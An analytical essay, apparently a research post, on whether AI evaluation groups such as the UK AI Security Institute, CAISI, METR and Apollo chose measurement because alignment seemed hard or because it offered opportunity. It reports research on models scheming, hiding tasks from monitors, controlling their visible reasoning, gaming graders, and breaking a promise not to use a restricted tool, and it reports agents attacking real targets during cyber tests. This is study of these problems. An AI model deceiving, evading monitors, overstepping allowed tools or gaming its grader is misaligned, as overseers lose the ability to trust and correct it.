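By February 2026 the fund had £27 million. Anthropic had backed it from the start, and Microsoft and OpenAI now joined. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, almost half of the new money. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and chose 60, which works out at about £450,000 per project.

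These are research projects, not evaluations. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. Both use ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that may make it easier to predict what kind of model results.

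Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, said at the launch that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". This is nearly the premise of the difficulty explanation. But someone who turns to measurement because they think research will come too late shouldn't expect much from 60 more research projects, and the institute apparently thought they were worth funding. Its leaders seem to have been worried about time but had not given up on the research.

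The fund suited ministers as well. Kyle said it would help protect the public from AI's most serious risks, and the government argued that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan similarly said that Britain could benefit fully from AI only if people trusted it. ARIA, a British research funding agency that backed the project, had already announced a £59 million program on AI safety. Alignment research had become part of the government's plan for economic growth, and AI companies were offering to help pay for it, so an institute that simply followed demand might well have started the same fund.

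In February 2026, both the AI Security Institute and the government said that a second round would open that summer. By August, the institute was calling a similar program "unlikely" in 2026 on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The government had moved the institute to the prime minister's department in July, and in August the institute was dealing with a serious incident in its own tests, but neither event was necessarily related to the decision.

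If the institute moved the money to work on hacking or crime, the missing round is evidence that its support for alignment research depended on what ministers wanted. If it had too few people to review another 800 applications, or wanted to see what the first 60 projects produced, the missing round is hardly evidence of anything.

### The American renaming

The American government changed its evaluators' work more than the British government did. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the AI industry's main point of contact for testing. NIST, its parent agency, also tasks it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

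The center was instructed to focus on "demonstrable risks." A tester can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack by giving it one to carry out, but nobody can demonstrate that people would lose control of a superhuman system before one exists. If the center keeps to its instruction, it will tend to miss the danger that pessimists about alignment fear most, at least until early signs of it appear in existing models.

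In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) lists the center's focus areas as adoption of AI in the American economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment could include watching for misaligned agents, but someone who thought alignment was already solved could accept the whole list.

The American government was still interested in alignment research, though such research wasn't the center's job. Transformer notes that the White House had called for similar funding a week before Britain launched the Alignment Project.

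The center kept testing American models, and its access to them grew. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply models with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the models can do when they don't refuse. According to the announcement, the government had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives.

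### The June 2026 order and the halt in publication

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave some of the most sensitive testing to other agencies. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), several agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether a model's score makes it a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely.

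The order creates a capability threshold, but developers whose models cross it don't have to improve protections or stop. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement. It increased official demand for measurement but made little use of measurement to restrain development.

A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted the center. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the instruction as an order to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in a letter to let the center publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models and argued that open findings help other researchers.

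In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) described the halt as censorship of a civilian agency. She accepted that a secret test makes it harder for adversaries to learn which attacks the government can detect. But participating companies would presumably learn their own models' scores, and the public would learn nothing. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials had finished the voluntary testing framework in August but still hadn't released it.

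This kind of secrecy should bother an evaluator who hopes to justify limits on AI much more than one who mainly wants to do useful tests. Officials can still act on a confidential result, but nobody can use it to persuade voters, other governments or rival companies to accept a slowdown.

ABC News' November report that the center had stopped publishing its research was too sweeping. NIST lists several publications from after the reported halt:

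| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese model |
| July 23 | Joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 | A Chinese model's hacking ability |
| After August 14 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | A Chinese model |
| October | Guidance on incidents during training and testing | AI agents that don't act as intended |
| November 24 | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | Testing methods |

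All the assessments are of Chinese models, as are the two DeepSeek assessments that the center published between its renaming and the reported halt. The White House may therefore have stopped the center only from reporting on American models, or the center may have regained some freedom to publish.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable model with downloadable weights at the time of its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model released about six months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how Kimi K3 performed on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, a test the British institute also uses. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its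 safeguards didn't stop it from attempting it.

Tests like these measure misuse and China's progress, and they reveal nothing about whether their authors think alignment is hard.

The center returned to misalignment that October under a different label. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives developers voluntary advice on incidents in which AI systems "do not act as intended or authorized".

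By then the evidence about misalignment had also changed, which confounds the comparison with 2025. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during the British institute's own cyber tests. The institute saw this as a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape" and paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was able to resume most of its testing around the start of October. Once agents were attacking real targets without authorization, a government could want work on misalignment for ordinary security reasons. The best period for the comparison is therefore the year or so after the renamings, before these incidents.

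### METR and Apollo

Neither METR nor Apollo had "safety" in its name, and neither reported to a government minister. After the two governments changed their emphasis, Apollo kept testing for scheming, and METR focused more on misalignment through its work on monitors and rogue agents. Neither group made weapons or crime its main subject, although governments were asking for more work on both.

The difficulty explanation predicts this, but the two groups gave up very little by keeping their priorities. Apollo's customers, AI companies, kept buying its evaluations. METR lived mainly on donations, and the official bodies in London and Brussels that supported its work were still interested in loss of control. The change in government priorities would have been a hard test for a private group that depended on the American center for its income, but neither METR nor Apollo appears to have done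 so.

Specialization could also explain their consistency. Apollo had spent two years learning to build situations in which a model might deceive its developer. To compete with the governments on weapons evaluations, it would have had to hire biologists and start late. Staying with scheming made business sense, and it was also a sensible choice for people worried about alignment.

| | Name | Staff and money | Tests and research |
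|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | "Safety" became "Security" in February 2025 | From just over 30 technical researchers in 2024 to over 100 technical staff in 2026, and £27 million for alignment grants | Kept its earlier subjects, and added crime and much more on control and misalignment |
| American center | Lost "Safety" in June 2025, gained "Super Intelligence" in autumn 2026 | $10 million a year and no permanent leader in November 2026 | Published joint tests of American models in 2024, then assessments of Chinese models |
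| METR | No change | $17 million grant in 2024, and 25 technical staff in 2026 | Added monitoring, rogue agents and the speed of AI research |
| Apollo | No change | Became a company in January 2026 | Kept testing for scheming, and added a monitoring product |

The column of names is the least useful. In 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports that NASA was hurrying to change its communications and computer systems. These changes don't show that NASA's staff had revised their views on AI. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the international network of government institutes also dropped "AI Safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation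 and Science. Canada, a member, still calls its own body an AI Safety Institute.

### Whose priorities the institutes reveal

Civil servants work for ministers, so everything the two government bodies did may reveal what ministers want and very little about what researchers believe. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" Britain's AI Security Institute, which described itself as a directorate of his department. In the United States, the government wrote the center's list of dangers, renegotiated its agreements and reportedly told it what not to publish.

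The strength of the objection depends on how much freedom the researchers had. Let *q* be the probability that the staff made a particular decision themselves. Then:

P(act) = *q* × P(act | staff decide) + (1 − *q*) × P(act | ministers decide)

This example uses the Alignment Project with invented numbers. Suppose that staff who were free to choose would start such a fund with probability 0.8 if they had gone into evaluation because alignment is hard, and 0.4 if they had gone into it for the opportunity. Suppose also that ministers would start one with probability 0.5, whatever their staff believed. If the staff certainly decided, the likelihood ratio is 2, and an observer who began with 50% confidence in the difficulty explanation should become 67% confident. If there is only a 30% chance that the staff decided, the probabilities of the fund being started are 0.59 and 0.47, and her confidence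 should rise only to 56%. If ministers certainly decided, her confidence shouldn't change.

British researchers seem to have had some freedom. Kyle's letter asked for wider testing and a crime team, but not for an alignment fund. The institute found more than a dozen outside partners to help pay for one, the Alignment Project, and its chief scientist argued for it because alignment was moving too slowly. But ministers could have refused, and may have thought of the fund themselves, and Kyle publicly supported it. The project is therefore modest evidence that senior people at the institute considered alignment urgent and unfinished. It is also evidence against the idea that they had turned to measurement because they thought alignment research was futile.

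The American staff had much less freedom. ABC News reports that the center's director was out within days of being hired in April 2026, and that the next one resigned after a few months. By November, the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center to report to it informally. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the center's findings, while others hoped it might bring more money. In either case *q* is close to zero, and many of the staff could be very worried about misalignment even if their list of tests omits it.

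The British institute has to satisfy AI developers as well as ministers. It can't force a company to hand over a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test their new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. It had dropped that request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). For a few weeks, a foreign government could have decided which models British researchers tested, regardless of what the researchers or their own ministers thought about alignment.

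Government researchers can resign, and the American center has lost staff, though ABC News doesn't report why they left. If a researcher quit because she could no longer study misalignment, that would be stronger evidence of her beliefs than any assessment the center has published. What she did next would be even stronger evidence, because the government would no longer be choosing her work.

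## Whether evaluators take up alignment research again

Evaluators outside government can mostly choose their own work, and a few used to do alignment research. Those who left because the research looked hopeless are likely to return when it looks more promising, while those who left because evaluation was a better opportunity are likely to return when alignment offers money, access to models or eager customers.

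Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of evaluator returns to alignment research with probability 0.5 if the change she was waiting for has happened, and 0.1 if it hasn't. If alignment has become more promising but no better funded, the likelihood ratio is 5, and a return raises an observer's confidence in the difficulty explanation from 50% to 83%. If alignment has become better funded but no more promising, the ratio is 0.2, and a return lowers the observer's confidence from 50% to 17%. If both have happened, the ratio is 1, and the observer learns nothing from a return.

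Unfortunately, alignment research tends to become more tractable and better funded at the same time. Donors like to pay for research that seems to be working, and well-funded research is more likely to work. Progress in AI also brings both changes. When a model deceives people, alignment researchers have something to experiment on, and the company that built the model has a reason to pay for the experiments.

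The test also applies to few people. By Barnes's count, only four to six METR employees had done full-time technical safety work before joining, so most of the staff have no alignment career to return to.

### A group that said research was too slow

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a useful comparison because it openly gave the reason outsiders often attribute to evaluators. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy had become its top priority. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend the most advanced AI research.

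Even MIRI had seen an opportunity. It noted that people had become much more willing to discuss extinction since ChatGPT's release, and it had grown somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt development "for a very long time". But pessimism about alignment research was clearly a large part of its reasoning, since an organization that expected the research to finish in time would have had little use for such a long halt.

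MIRI also kept supporting some technical research. A group can therefore keep funding alignment work after it stops expecting the work to succeed in time, which makes such funding weaker evidence of optimism than it might seem.

After losing confidence in alignment research, MIRI tried to persuade politicians and the public directly rather than start measuring models. This is only one case, but it suggests that deep pessimism about alignment leads more naturally to campaigning than to evaluation, because someone who already wants a halt doesn't need to wait for an alarming test result. METR and Apollo have published nothing as blunt as MIRI's statements about alignment research, but bluntness is also riskier for them because they need companies to give them access to models.

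### Christiano's return to theory

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept its theory group when METR left in 2023. The split probably did the theorists little harm, since the two teams had always worked separately and had shared an organization mostly for convenience. ARC lost more when Christiano left for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. On his website, he describes his role there as technical lead.

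ARC's theorists made conceptual progress without him. *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports that this progress was faster than at any time since the author first interned at ARC in 2022. Most of it came from adopting a more specific goal, which was to understand a neural network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

Sampling means running a model many times and counting what happens, and most evaluations work this way. It is a poor way to find rare disasters. If a model would cause a catastrophe once in a billion runs, the chance that a million test runs would include none is:

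(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.9%

ARC hopes to estimate such probabilities from the calculations inside the model instead. Under a plan it described in 2026, developers would then train the model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe was acceptably small, using the same estimate to measure the danger and to help reduce it.

In August 2026 Christiano came back to lead this work. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and it doesn't suggest that alignment has become easier. Developers who penalize bad behaviour might end up with models that still pursue reward but try harder to avoid the penalty. Christiano thought recent evidence had made this failure look more likely.

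He argued that ARC had the most promising backup plan. The plan depends on two bets. One is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he considered very likely. The other is that an automated search can find the explanation without much more effort than training took to produce the behaviour, and he gave this less than even odds. He saw about a 10% chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers obsolete. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of takeover by about 2%, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

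Christiano didn't give every step between the 10% and the 2%, but an example with invented numbers can show how they might fit together. If success would halve the risk, and starting now raised the chance of success from 6% to 10%, the reduction would be 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%. He thought very few other projects could compete with that, even though it seems tiny.

His reasoning shows why the simple version of the test fails. A backup plan becomes more valuable as the main plan looks worse, so pessimism about existing methods can lead a researcher to take up alignment theory as well as to abandon it. His return followed ARC's best year in some time, which fits the idea that people go back when research looks more tractable. But he also wrote that the safety community was undervaluing this kind of work, and an opportunity-driven researcher looks for neglected projects with room to grow.

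Christiano also disagreed with Barnes's argument that researchers who expect much better models soon should mainly want more time. He agreed that extra time would be valuable, but he expected that period to be chaotic, with people focused mostly on immediate threats. He thought AI systems might still be poor at strategy and conceptual research, and people might not be able to check unfamiliar ideas quickly enough to rely on them. So he didn't want everyone to concentrate on buying time for "those future people".

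He also had a more direct concern about measurement. If testers detected misalignment, developers "may not have great responses available". They could put more effort into existing methods, but those might no longer work, and he thought uncontrollable AI would probably not be delayed by four years even after dramatic evidence of danger. Barnes and Christiano worked together on METR's early strategy, and this evidence suggests they disagree more about how much future AI will help researchers than about how hard alignment is.

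One of Christiano's readers doubted that any real alignment methods existed. The reader thought most work called alignment consisted of rewarding models in situations loosely associated with good behaviour, and saw no technique in use that had a chance of scaling further. Christiano counted such work among the existing methods and gave it better odds of scaling. If two well-informed people disagree this much about the state of the field, an observer will struggle to tell whether alignment had become more tractable by the time someone returned to it.

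Christiano did not leave government completely either, and stayed on as an adviser to the American center one day a week. When he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would take no part in the center's model evaluations or in anything there concerning OpenAI. His recusal ended his role in government testing, but the obvious reason for it is a conflict of interest rather than a low opinion of tests.

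### What METR added

METR began to study monitoring in late 2025, and much of its new work appeared in 2026. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an AI agent tried to carry out a hidden task alongside its assigned one. Another model reviewed the agent's actions and tried to detect the hidden task. METR varied the strength of both models to see how well a weaker monitor could catch a stronger agent.

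In April METR trained four models to study how well models can control what appears in their written reasoning. A model that controls it well could hide a plan from anyone reading. The training used small sets of examples in which the models followed instructions about how to reason. METR reported that the average rate at which they followed such instructions on unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. METR changed the models only to find out how easily reading their reasoning might weaken as a safeguard.

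The Frontier Risk Report followed in May. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) explains why current models would struggle to exploit the weaknesses METR had found in Anthropic's monitors. The researcher who disabled or fooled the monitors had planned the attacks in private notes, and the plan would have been caught almost immediately by monitors that could read those notes. In October a METR employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system with someone from Redwood Research, and they found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of misalignment that month.

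All of this assesses alignment or the safeguards against its failure. OpenAI can become safer by fixing the weaknesses, but the fixes won't change its models' goals. People in the field disagree about whether such work counts as alignment research. Some use the term for nearly all technical safety work, while others reserve it for research that makes models aligned. METR has moved much closer to alignment research under the broad definition, but hardly at all under the narrow one.

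METR's hiring is similarly hard to interpret. It now lists Ryan Greenblatt among its technical staff. An online profile still listed him as chief scientist at Redwood, the AI control group, as late as June 2026, so he probably moved in the second half of the year. Ajeya Cotra had joined by the spring, after years of making grants for AI safety. Greenblatt's arrival might mean that METR is taking up alignment, or that another safety researcher has left for measurement.

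METR has practical reasons for the change. Barnes said in 2024 that it tests whatever the case for safety most depends on. That is no longer the models' weak ability. METR's older tests are also becoming less useful. Its job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, calls the time horizon "close to saturation", meaning that the best models complete nearly all the tasks, and mentions that METR has recently begun to measure what models are inclined to do. An evaluator worried about alignment and one looking for a fresh, useful project would both have made this change at this point.

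### Apollo's studies of training

Apollo has moved further. On its first anniversary, Apollo Research (2024) called itself "an evaluation organization", although its interpretability team had also published three papers. Two years later, *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced that the organization's agenda had shifted from testing for scheming to a "Science of Scheming", and that evaluations were now its second priority. Apollo wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail.

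The change had started to show in 2025, when Apollo and OpenAI tested a possible treatment for scheming. They used covert actions as a substitute for scheming itself. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written rules against covert action and trained them to apply the rules in their reasoning. They trained in a narrow set of situations, then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives the results:

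| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, but the models also mentioned being tested more often. In a separate experiment with o3, the researchers showed that thinking about being tested makes covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement might disappear outside a test. If every additional mention had prevented one covert action, the extra mentions would explain about 17% of the improvement in o3 (2.2 of 12.6 points) and about 55% in o4-mini (4.6 of 8.4). The true share could be higher, because a model might recognize a test without writing it down.

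The researchers also trained a version of o4-mini to have a secret goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, but when they probed further, they still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. They didn't try to make the model resist the training, as a real schemer might. When they gave the ordinary treated model more training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo concluded that the treatment wouldn't be enough for future models.

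This was a real but partial attempt to produce alignment. It left open whether a model might behave honestly only when it expects honesty to be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo and OpenAI (2026), describes a way to test for this.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader, the program or person that scores its work, rewards a certain behaviour while its developer wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often each copy showed the behaviour:

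grader gap = rate when the grader wants it and the developer doesn't − rate when the developer wants it and the grader doesn't

A model that obeys its developer would have a negative gap, and one that follows the grader would have a positive one. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

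The method also worked on an open model that Redwood had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. Its average grader gap on a coding-style test was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. But reward-seeking may not grow in every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect.

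In December Apollo Research turned to studying what produces misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the source. Its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, shows the kind of result this research might give. It proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In a simplified example, a model can earn 1,000 rewards spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn at most 100 of them, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward could earn all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, each trick can earn at most ten, but the habit could still earn all 1,000. In the toy model, the habit can outcompete the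 tricks even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough.

The July study assesses alignment, and the December paper explains part of how training might undermine it. Neither makes a model safer yet, but both are about how to train models, so they are closer to producing alignment than METR's tests of monitors are.

Apollo's work on possible treatments is some evidence that its staff don't consider alignment hopeless. It is weaker evidence that they consider it easy, because the results were mostly discouraging. Apollo also had good opportunities to do this research, since OpenAI supplied saved versions of o3 from the middle of training, which outsiders rarely get to study. In July 2026 Apollo argued that outside assessment of training runs should become standard. It would be well placed to sell such assessments, so the scientific question and a possible market again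 appeared at about the same time.

### The reasons they gave

None of these groups explained a move towards alignment by saying that the problem had become easier, or that somebody had offered to pay.

| | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | From technical research to policy and public communication | Research is too slow, and an international halt looks somewhat more achievable |
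| METR, 2025–2026 | Added tests of monitors and of agents' motives | It tests whatever the case for safety depends on |
| Apollo, 2026 | From testing for scheming to studying how it arises | Tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" |
| Christiano, 2026 | From government back to alignment theory | Existing methods may fail, and ARC's approach is promising and undervalued |

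Only MIRI's reason closely matches the difficulty explanation, and MIRI isn't an evaluation organization. Apollo's reason concerns the limits of measurement. A group could discover those limits whether it took up testing in despair over alignment or because it saw a gap in the market.

Geoffrey Irving comes closest to the complete pattern. He went into government because progress on alignment was slow, and he later left to help found an alignment nonprofit. The difficulty explanation predicts that he would return once he felt more hopeful. But he still had serious doubts about the leading companies' plan, so confidence in existing methods probably didn't bring him back. He may have seen a better method or thought that time was running out. Alignment also had more money by then, including the fund his own institute had started.

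A change of direction by Christiano in 2027 could be easier to interpret. He expects that if ARC's bet is going to fail, its researchers have a significant chance of knowing within six to 12 months of his return, or by about August 2027. If the bet fails while ARC still has plenty of money, and he goes back to testing models, a lack of funding won't explain the move.

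## Why the signs often fail to separate the explanations

People who disagree about alignment often have good reasons to act the same way, so most of the evidence about evaluators is much weaker than a change of direction by Christiano in 2027 would be.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, used the ultimatum game to show how easily the same behavior can come from different motives. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists took this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski imagined six kinds of proposer, combining two aims with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Three kinds wanted only to maximize their own share, and the other three cared equally about both players. Four of the six offered half, including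 two of the selfish ones, who feared that the other player would reject a smaller offer.

An evaluator's decision to measure is ambiguous in the same way.

### How signs lose their force

Support for a policy is a weak sign when the policy was designed to win broad agreement. ARC Evals, for example, designed responsible scaling policies to appeal to opposed camps. The more such a policy appeals to both, the less an organization's support for it helps separate the two explanations.

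The same person can also have both motives. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that many safety advocates, including his own company, had concentrated on policies that would give the world more insight into AI or prepare it to react quickly. He thought these policies weren't enough, but they "felt like all that was possible". Someone who reasons this way is worried about AI and is also choosing what is feasible, so evidence of one motive isn't evidence against the other.

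An organization's members may disagree, as ARC Evals' staff did about pauses. They can still adopt one plan, because each can support it for their own reasons.

Outsiders also study only the groups that survived, and METR, Apollo and Epoch AI survived partly because they found people to pay them. A founder who took up testing only because alignment seemed too hard, and who soon ran out of money, has probably left nothing to examine. The surviving groups would almost certainly have funding under either explanation, so their funding can't help an observer choose between the two.

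Difficulty and opportunity often change together. METR gained access to companies' internal models for its Frontier Risk Report while those models were becoming more alarming. Both changes give an evaluator reason to study misalignment.

People can come up with an explanation for almost any decision once they know what it was. Christiano's return to alignment theory, for example, could be explained by either hope or alarm.

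### Counting one sign twice

An observer can also go wrong by treating signs as separate when they aren't. Suppose she begins with even odds and learns two facts about a group. Each has a probability of 0.7 if difficulty drove its choice and 0.3 if opportunity did. If the facts are independent under each explanation, she can multiply their likelihood ratios:

7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or about 5.4

Her confidence in the difficulty explanation rises from 50% to 84%. But if the second fact repeats the first, she could have predicted it with certainty under either explanation. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so her confidence stays at the 70% it reached after the first fact.

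Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second fact repeats the first half the time and is independent otherwise. Once she knows the first, the probability of the second is 0.85 under difficulty (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) and 0.65 under opportunity (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3). The likelihood ratio for the second fact is only about 1.3, and her confidence reaches 75%.

The mistake grows quickly as she adds signs. Seven signs of this strength would make her 99.7% sure if they were independent, but she should still be at 70% if the other six only repeated the first.

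Several signs about evaluators overlap in this way. The agreement among Barnes's four public explanations of METR is mostly evidence that she is consistent. Apollo chose scheming as its specialty early on, so it was likely to keep testing for it when governments changed their priorities, whatever its motive. A donor who fears loss of control can influence both a group's income and its choice of tests. Even different people's opinions may share a source, since Barnes, Christiano and Irving all worked at OpenAI.

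An observer can guard against this by asking how likely each new fact would be under each explanation, given the facts already known. If it would be equally likely under both, it doesn't help to tell them apart, however striking it looks on its own.

### Measuring in order to find out

A third possible explanation is that a founder doesn't know how hard alignment is and measures to find out before deciding what to do about it.

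Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an unusually full statement of this reasoning, although Anthropic is a developer, not an evaluation organization. In its optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already largely sufficient for alignment. In its intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In its pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are, so they should not build one.

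Anthropic made it a top priority to learn which scenario is real. It argued that better ways to identify unsafe systems would be useful in all three. In an optimistic scenario they would show that systems are safe, in an intermediate one they would help developers keep the risk low, and in a pessimistic one they would help convince others that the problem has no solution.

A developer has a commercial reason to like this position, because the developer can keep building models while it investigates. But people without that commercial interest were also uncertain, including Christiano in 2023. Barnes told Filan that the aim was to keep the world from being surprised, which also makes most sense if nobody is sure what is coming.

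A small calculation shows who should find measurement most attractive. Suppose a decision-maker can pause or continue AI development. Pausing causes 3 units of harm. Continuing causes 10 if the systems are dangerous and none if they aren't. The decision-maker thinks they are dangerous with probability *p*.

Without a test, she picks whichever option has the lower expected cost, so she expects to lose 3 or 10*p*, whichever is smaller. A perfect test lets her pause only when the systems really are dangerous, which reduces her expected cost to 3*p*. The test is worth the difference:

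value of a perfect test = min(3, 10*p*) − 3*p*

| Probability of danger | Choice without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Continue | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 30% | Either | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 50% | Pause | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 95% | Pause | 3 | 2.85 | 0.15 |

If she thinks disaster is 95% likely, she would pause even without the test. The test helps only in the 5% of cases where the pause would have been unnecessary, so it is worth 5% of 3, or 0.15. If she thinks disaster is 10% likely, she would continue without the test, which helps only in the 10% of cases where continuing would have led to disaster. The test is worth most at 30%, where neither choice looks better to her.

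The calculation illustrates an old theorem. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, although philosophers more often cite I. J. Good's 1967 version. In its standard form, the theorem is that someone can't expect to make a worse decision by first finding out which of several possibilities is true, if finding out uses up no money, time or anything else she values. She can expect to make a better decision if some possible result would change her choice.

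So measurement appeals most to people who are undecided about what to do. Someone who founds a testing group may be neither confident that alignment is hard nor just taking convenient work. Someone already sure that alignment would fail might campaign for a halt instead, as MIRI did.

Someone can be undecided about what to do without thinking that danger and safety are equally likely. If continuing with dangerous systems caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, the test would be worth most at a 3% probability of danger. At 10% it would be worth 2.7, and its value would keep falling as the probability rose. When the possible disaster is very large, even someone fairly optimistic about alignment can have a strong reason to measure.

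Adding uncertainty as a third explanation weakens evidence that seemed to favour difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of groups driven by difficulty, 90% of those driven by uncertainty and 60% of those driven by opportunity would test for misalignment. If an observer starts by giving each explanation a one-third chance, learning that a group runs such tests raises her confidence in difficulty only to 37.5%, the same as for uncertainty, and lowers her confidence in opportunity to 25%. The tests are evidence against opportunity, but difficulty is still less likely than not.

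### Imperfect tests and other people's decisions

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous systems but raises a false alarm on 20% of safe ones. If the probability of danger is 30%, the test raises an alarm 38% of the time, and the resulting pauses add 1.14 to the expected loss. It misses a dangerous system 6% of the time, which adds another 0.6. The total expected loss is 1.74, compared with 3 without the test, so the test is worth 1.26.

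At 50% the same test is worth 0.5, and at 10% only 0.02. At 95% it is worth nothing, because the probability of danger would still be 83% after a reassuring result, and the decision-maker would pause anyway. A flawed test is therefore useful to a narrower range of undecided people than a perfect one.

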